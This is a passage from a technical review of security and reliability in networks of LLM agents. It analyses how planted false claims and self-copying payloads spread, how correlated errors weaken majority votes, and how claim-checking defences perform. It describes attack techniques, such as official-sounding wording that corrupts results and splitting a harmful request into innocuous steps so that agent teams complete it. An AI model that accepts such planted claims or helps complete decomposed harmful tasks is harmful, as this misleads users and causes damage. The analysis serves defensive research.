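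The plateau in the last column has the same cause. Only two of the six reliability levels made an agent vulnerable, so the average share of infected agents could not exceed one third. The test confirms that Grok 4.3 can carry out the mechanism in the equations, but it doesn't measure how easily the model accepts false claims when nobody supplies reliability scores. It also doesn't measure how extra links affect accuracy when there is no false claim, so it provides no evidence that a network with an intermediate number of links works best.

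### How susceptible are real agents?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) provides a more natural measurement by showing 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. On average, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 40.8% of cases, but no other model exceeded 16.9%.

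All of these rates are below the example's limit of 0.52, so a network with 16 neighbours per agent would meet both requirements. But the rates measure the effect of seven participants who all agree, and a single infected neighbour may be less persuasive. A deliberate attack may be more persuasive. At the highest success rate in *AgentWorm*, 84%, no network in the example would meet both requirements. The exposure of 0.12 is also an assumption, and doubling it would halve the limit.

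Susceptibility seems to fall as models improve. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents running on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommend songs after seeing how often earlier agents had recommended them. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less influenced by earlier choices. But the task had no false answers, so the results can't be used to set a value for s.

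The invasion factor also uses the same susceptibility for every network, but Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that susceptibility changes with the number of contacts. They told agents running on the small model Mistral 7B how many of the accounts each agent followed had shared a political post. When two of ten accounts had shared it, agents almost never did, but when 20 of 100 had, agents shared it with a probability of 0.20 to 0.94, depending on the post.

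This can reverse the effect of extra links. An agent was very likely to share one post, about gun rights, after seeing that one of its three contacts had shared it. To reach half the population, that post had to start with about 3% of agents on a random network with two links per agent, but about 6% when agents had five. The other three posts spread more easily on the network with more links, as expected from the theorem. An operator would therefore have to measure susceptibility at the number of links the agents will have.

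The arrangement of the links can matter too. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, with claims about the next day's weather. An agent's chance of adopting a claim stayed low while few peers endorsed it, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. Claims that need several endorsements spread better where linked agents have many neighbours in common, because several of those neighbours can endorse a claim to the same agent.

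In the theorem, all regular networks with k* links per agent are equally good. But in simulations with 30 Qwen agents, the claim reached an average of 67% of agents on a clustered ring and 43% on a random network with the same average number of links. For claims that need several endorsements, the circle described earlier would probably be a poor choice, and an operator should link agents at random but give each the same number of links.

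### What correlated errors do to accuracy

The accuracy requirement assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. Language models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of extra votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a group of n models is worth:

n/[1 + (n − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli's main test, nine models from seven families had a φ of 0.39 and were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent, and the best single model did almost as well as the whole group.

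In the 32-agent example, the target requires about 17 independent votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the accuracy of a majority vote when errors are correlated. By that formula, a φ of only 0.02 raises the number of votes needed from 17 to 25. Each agent then needs 24 neighbours, and the susceptibility limit drops from 0.52 to 0.35. At a φ of 0.03, even the complete network narrowly misses the target. The more correlated the errors are, the more links the team needs, and added links make it easier for a false claim to spread.

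A larger team doesn't solve this. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that correlated majorities keep making errors however many agents vote. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying judgements, a different measure from φ, the accuracy of an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated ρ from the votes of 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. For open-weight models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. With p = 65%, that limits the majority to about 69%, and the 90% target is out of reach unless ρ is below about 0.09. Repeated samples from the same model had a median ρ of 1.00, so a team of identical agents may gain almost nothing from voting.

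Better models may help less than their individual scores suggest. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

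These correlations come from models that answered the same questions using the same material. Agents that consult different documents may make more independent errors, so giving each agent its own evidence could help more than giving it more neighbours.

Checking answers can also reduce the number of links a team needs. *Odds Law* (2026) considers a checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, with agents trying again after a rejection. Each check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, so an agent that is right 65% of the time would reach 88% after one check. If errors were independent, a vote with two neighbours would then be right 96% of the time, and at an exposure of 0.12 the false claim could not take hold on such a sparse network. The benefit disappears if an attacker finds false claims that the checker accepts as often as correct answers.

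## What experiments on network shape have found

Several experiments have tested whether teams with fewer links are safer, and their results seem to conflict. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) exposed teams to misinformation, bias and harmful content. According to the summary in *Topology Matters* (2025), dense networks were easier to corrupt, agents far from the attacker were safer, and star-like networks, built around one central hub, got much worse under attack. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that dense networks spread planted errors more and that moderately sparse networks usually gave the best results on tasks.

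By contrast, *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra links make a team more resilient to faulty agents. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a star was either safer or more dangerous than a complete network, depending on the attacker's position. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that the riskiest network changes with the task and the model. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a codeword reached nearly every agent in a star, a chain and a complete network.

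Much of the disagreement between experiments disappears when each type of failure is considered separately. Links between agents help a self-copying payload spread, but they can also bring in correct answers that outvote a mistake or make up for a random fault. A harmful user request doesn't have to spread at all, and its success depends largely on how much of the request each agent sees.

| Experiment | Agents and models | Networks | What the researchers introduced | What counted as failure |
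|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, codeword test | 5, model not named | Star, one-way chain, complete | A meaningless codeword | An agent repeats the codeword |
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* | 6, from six model families | Star, complete | One attacker | The attack succeeds by round ten |
| Passaro and colleagues | 10,000 simulated, with response patterns from four models | Fully mixed, and random networks with equal or unequal degrees | Agents that always use one word | The population switches to that word |
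| *ResMAS* | 10 to 20 in the main tests, Qwen2.5-32B | Random and optimised networks | Random answers at a set rate | The majority vote is wrong |
| Hagag and colleagues | 4 or 5, mainly GPT-4o | Star, chain, mesh | A harmful request from the user | The team completes the harmful task |

### Why the average degree misleads

The star of ten agents described earlier has an average degree of only 1.8 but a spectral radius of 3. If the hub has the value 3 and every other agent has the value 1, replacing each value with the sum of its neighbours' values gives the hub 9 and the others 3. Every value has tripled, so 3 is an eigenvalue. It is also the largest, because in a connected network an eigenvalue that corresponds to all-positive values always is.

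The number also measures how fast infections can multiply. An infected outer agent can infect only the hub, but an infected hub can infect nine others. Over two steps, the possible infections multiply by nine, which is the same as multiplying by three at each step.

The ring of ten agents has one more link than the star and a slightly higher average degree, but its spectral radius is lower, at 2. At a recovery rate of 0.3, the threshold is β = 0.10 for the star and 0.15 for the ring. Replacing the ring with a star therefore removes a link but makes it easier for a payload to take hold.

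The gap between a star's spectral radius and its average degree widens in larger teams. A star of n agents has a spectral radius of √(n − 1), while its average degree stays below 2. With 101 agents, the spectral radius is 10, the same as in a network where every agent has ten links.

### A codeword that copies itself

Xie and colleagues ran five agents for five rounds and gave one of them a random codeword. An agent counted as infected only if its output contained the exact codeword. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each network and fitted transmission and recovery rates to the results. The table also gives each network's spectral radius λ, which is calculated from its links. A one-way link means that one agent can read another's messages.

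| Network | One-way links | Spectral radius λ | Fitted β | Fitted γ | β × λ | Agents infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Complete | 20 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |

The complete network has twice the spectral radius of the star, but each of its links transmitted the codeword only about half as well, so β × λ is nearly the same for both. Agents that read four messages per round may pay less attention to each one. If so, the extra links added little risk of spread, much as they would if agents had a fixed message budget. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of shape from that of message volume, because agents read a total of 20 messages per round in the complete network and eight in the star. The fitted rates are also rough, because the method starts every agent at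 the same average level of infection and so ignores where the codeword entered.

The chain shows a limit of the spectral threshold. Its spectral radius is zero because no route leads back to an earlier agent, so Xie and colleagues' condition for growth, βλ > γ, is not met and predicts that the codeword won't spread widely. Yet it reached 92% of agents. The spectral radius describes whether an infection can sustain itself, but a payload in a short pipeline only has to pass each agent once. For such a team, the number of agents downstream of the entry point is a better guide to how far a payload can spread.

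In a second test, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data migration in teams of three or four agents, built with six common software frameworks. By the end, the notice had reached every agent in five of the frameworks and 89% of agents, on average, in the sixth. It moved through chains one step at a time, which gives an operator slightly longer to react, but reached everyone within three steps in networks where all agents shared one conversation. Agents assigned to review the work did not reliably stop the spread.

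In some attacks, the coordination software made a larger difference than the network's shape. When a false claim came with official-sounding wording such as "per company policy", it corrupted the final result in 100% of tasks with LangGraph but 32% to 52% with CrewAI, although both connect agents in a star. With the four other frameworks, which use chains or shared conversations, it corrupted the result in 85% to 100% of tasks. Without the official wording, most attacks failed. Differences in software and wording could easily hide any effect of the network's shape.

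### Checking claims without removing links

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that, unlike quarantine, leaves every link in place. It intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims, and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender for rewriting. How it handles uncertain claims depends on the mode. "Speed" forwards them with a warning label, "Balanced" verifies those that come from hubs, and "Strict" verifies them all.

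The final result was free of the false claim in 89% of runs with Speed, 93% with Balanced and 94% with Strict, averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. In a related test without a defence, only 2% of runs were free of it. Protection was weaker in the LangGraph star, where Speed kept the claim out of the final result in 58% of runs when the claim was worded to sound official.

The defence uses many more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and much more time. An undefended run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. Each usable, clean result took about 21,200 tokens and 150 seconds with Speed, and 57,600 tokens and 218 seconds with Strict. Two rival defences, one that checked whole messages and one that checked which agent could act next, were faster but often stopped the work along with the infection. They kept the final result clean in 79% and 76% of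 runs, but produced a result that was both clean and usable in only 11% and 16%.

All of these runs included an attack, so they don't show how the defence affects ordinary work. The verification step also used a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves. A team working on an unfamiliar problem may have no such knowledge base, which would leave more of its claims uncertain.

The fitted rates suggest that the defence slowed the spread without bringing it below the threshold. In the LangGraph star, Speed reduced β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents infected at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted recovery rate was zero, and without recovery any positive β is above the threshold. The model predicts that the claim would have kept spreading in a longer conversation.

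### An attacker at the hub

A star network can be the safest or the most dangerous in the same experiment, depending on where the payload enters. When Xie and colleagues planted the outdated notice at the hub, infection reached 100% in both LangGraph and CrewAI, compared with only 9.7% and 15.9% when they planted it in a worker. Both of the lower rates are below 25%, the share that one infected worker would make up in a team of four. If these rates count agents, the worker often ignored the notice or never got a turn.

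*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* includes a complete network for comparison. Averaged over six model families, two sets of questions and four styles of defending agent, the attack succeeded 65% of the time from the hub of a star and 24% from an outer position. In the complete network, where all positions are the same, it succeeded 33% of the time. An attacker who lands on a random agent in the star hits the hub one time in six, which gives an average of

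(65% + 5 × 24%)/6 = 31%.

The star, with five links, is therefore about as vulnerable to a randomly placed attacker as the complete network, with 15. It benefits an operator who can protect the hub especially well, but otherwise the hub may be an easy target.

Hubs were also the weak point in the much larger simulations by Passaro and colleagues. Their agents met in pairs and tried to agree on one of two words, and each based its choice on its last five meetings. After the population had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always used the other. On the network where links were distributed most unequally, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreed word was about 3% if they sat at the hubs, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they had few links. On a network where links were distributed more evenly, the shares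 were 6%, 13% and 15%.

Every network in these simulations had the same total number of meetings per round, but agents with more links had more meetings. Hubs had about 12.6 times as many as the agents with the fewest links. The 3% figure therefore reflects both the hubs' position and how much they talk. In a separate test without committed agents, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's partners before each meeting but kept each agent's number of links. Hubs still reached a high level of agreement before other agents, by nearly the same margin, so their lead came from talking more rather than from having fixed neighbours. The researchers did not repeat this control for the takeovers.

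### A minority that the others can outvote

Two of the networks in this study provide the cleanest test of shape. In one, each agent has four fixed partners, and in the other it can meet anyone. Agents average two meetings per round in both, so the number of messages is the same, in total and per agent. The next table gives the median share of the population that must be committed agents, placed at random, to overturn the agreed word. The preferred word is the one the fully mixed population tends to choose by itself.

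| Source of the response patterns | Preferred word, four partners | Preferred word, fully mixed | Other word, four partners | Other word, fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The four models tested are all old. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, the words were clearly easier to dislodge on the sparse network. With QwQ-32B, this was true only of the less popular word, and with Llama, the preferred word was harder to dislodge on the sparse network.

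For most models, then, sparse links helped the new word spread, whereas the spectral threshold predicts that they would hinder a self-copying payload. A likely reason is that an agent with four partners, one of them committed, hears the new word in a quarter of its meetings, so the committed agents can win over one small neighbourhood after another. In a fully mixed population, agents keep meeting the majority, which pulls them back. A stubborn group that promotes a false answer might benefit from sparse links in the same way, although neither word is wrong in these simulations.

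Sparse links also slowed ordinary agreement. With QwQ-32B, populations with four partners per agent took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to settle on a word as fully mixed ones, depending on the words. With 16 partners, they took at most 1.8 times as long. An operator could therefore remove most links from a large network and lose little speed, but cutting down to four partners per agent can slow agreement much more.

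In one case, large populations using Llama's response patterns always agreed on either "young" or "old" in a sparse network, where each agent had four fixed partners, but never when fully mixed. The benefit disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners, so it came from repeated contact with the same neighbours.

### Random faults

The faulty agents in *ResMAS* don't try to persuade anyone. In each round, every agent has a chance p of giving a random answer. Agents first answer alone, then revise their answers twice after reading those of their neighbours, and finally the whole team takes a majority vote. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at fault rate p, its resilience is

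R = (1/F(0)) × ∫ F(p) dp,

with the integral running from p = 0 to p = 1. A team whose accuracy never drops has a resilience of 1, and one whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero has 0.5. Because the formula divides by F(0), high resilience doesn't imply high accuracy. One team of ten agents had a resilience of 0.812 on a chess task but was right only 40.6% of the time without faults.

Zhou and colleagues, a different group from the developers of INFA-Guard, tested 30 random networks and found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. This makes sense for random faults, because two faulty agents rarely give the same wrong answer. Correct answers therefore usually outnumber any single mistake, and an agent that fails in one round can recover by reading its neighbours' answers in the next. The theorem on accuracy and containment describes a trade-off between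 this benefit of links and the spread of false claims. A self-copying payload removes the benefit because it makes every infected agent repeat the same thing.

However, each extra link also carried an extra answer in every round of revision, so the results from the 30 networks don't separate the effect of shape from that of message volume. A smaller comparison does, by keeping the number of agents, the number of links and the instructions the same. In that comparison, a hierarchical network was more resilient than a centralised one.

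Zhou and colleagues trained one model to propose networks and then had another rewrite each agent's instructions. Their main tests suggest that extra messages add little once a team is well designed. The designs' average resilience across three kinds of task and teams of 10, 15 and 20 agents was 0.81 with one link per agent and 0.82 with two or three. Doubling the team from 10 to 20 agents raised the average more, from 0.80 to 0.83. The instructions differed between designs, so these figures don't measure the effect of links alone.

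In a published example of the designs, ten agents each have the same number of links, while a competing method links several agents to one centre and leaves others isolated. Spreading the links evenly therefore seems to help against random faults without requiring more links, and it also keeps the spectral radius low.

### Harmful requests from outside

Hagag and colleagues tested whether teams of agents refuse harmful requests from a user when none of the agents is infected. The tasks involved browsing the web, writing code and operating a desktop computer. Four specialist agents were arranged as a star, a chain or a mesh in which any agent can pass work to any other. In each cell, the first figure is the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks they completed.

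| Arrangement | Web browsing | Writing code | Desktop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% / 93% | 9% / 58% | 5% / 2% |
| Star | 31% / 98% | 18% / 48% | 9% / 0% |
| Chain | 16% / 95% | 43% / 56% | 16% / 0% |
| Mesh | 7% / 81% | 21% / 54% | 14% / 0% |

The star was the riskiest arrangement for browsing but the safest team arrangement for the other two jobs. In the browsing star, a coordinator divides the request into single steps, such as clicking a button, and each specialist sees only a harmless-looking step. Agents in the mesh see the whole goal, and they refused 78% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% in the star. For writing code, the chain passes work from design to coding, review and testing. It refused only 8% of harmful requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this ordinary sequence makes a harmful request look like a normal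 specification.

The desktop results are less reliable. They come from only 44 harmful tasks, and the gap between the star and the chain is three tasks. GPT-4o could also complete almost none of the ordinary tasks.

The ranking also changed with the model. In the browsing tests, Qwen3-VL completed 37% of harmful tasks in the star and about 20% in the other two networks, while Llama 70B was about equally risky in the star and the mesh. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, completed at most 3% in any network. In the desktop tests, it completed 7% in the star and the mesh and 11% in the chain, the same as when it worked as a single agent. The choice of network may therefore matter less with a better-trained model, at least for requests like these.

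These comparisons change more than the network's shape. The star has a coordinator as a fifth agent, every agent in the mesh sees the goal, and the number of messages varies. Other results suggest that the division of work is the main cause. Hagag and colleagues kept the browsing team as a star but changed how it divided the job. The share of harmful tasks completed ranged from 3% to 38%, a wider range than between star, chain and mesh. A team with a coordinator and one general assistant that received an outline of the plan completed 5%, and a team with a coordinator and two specialists completed 38%.

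Another test kept the arrangement the same but let every agent see the team's full history. In the browsing mesh, this raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81% to 98%, while the share of harmful tasks completed rose only from 7% to 8%. In the coding mesh, shared history reduced harmful tasks from 21% to 15% and raised ordinary ones from 54% to 62%. In the coding star, however, harmful tasks rose from 18% to 24% and ordinary ones fell from 48% to 38%.
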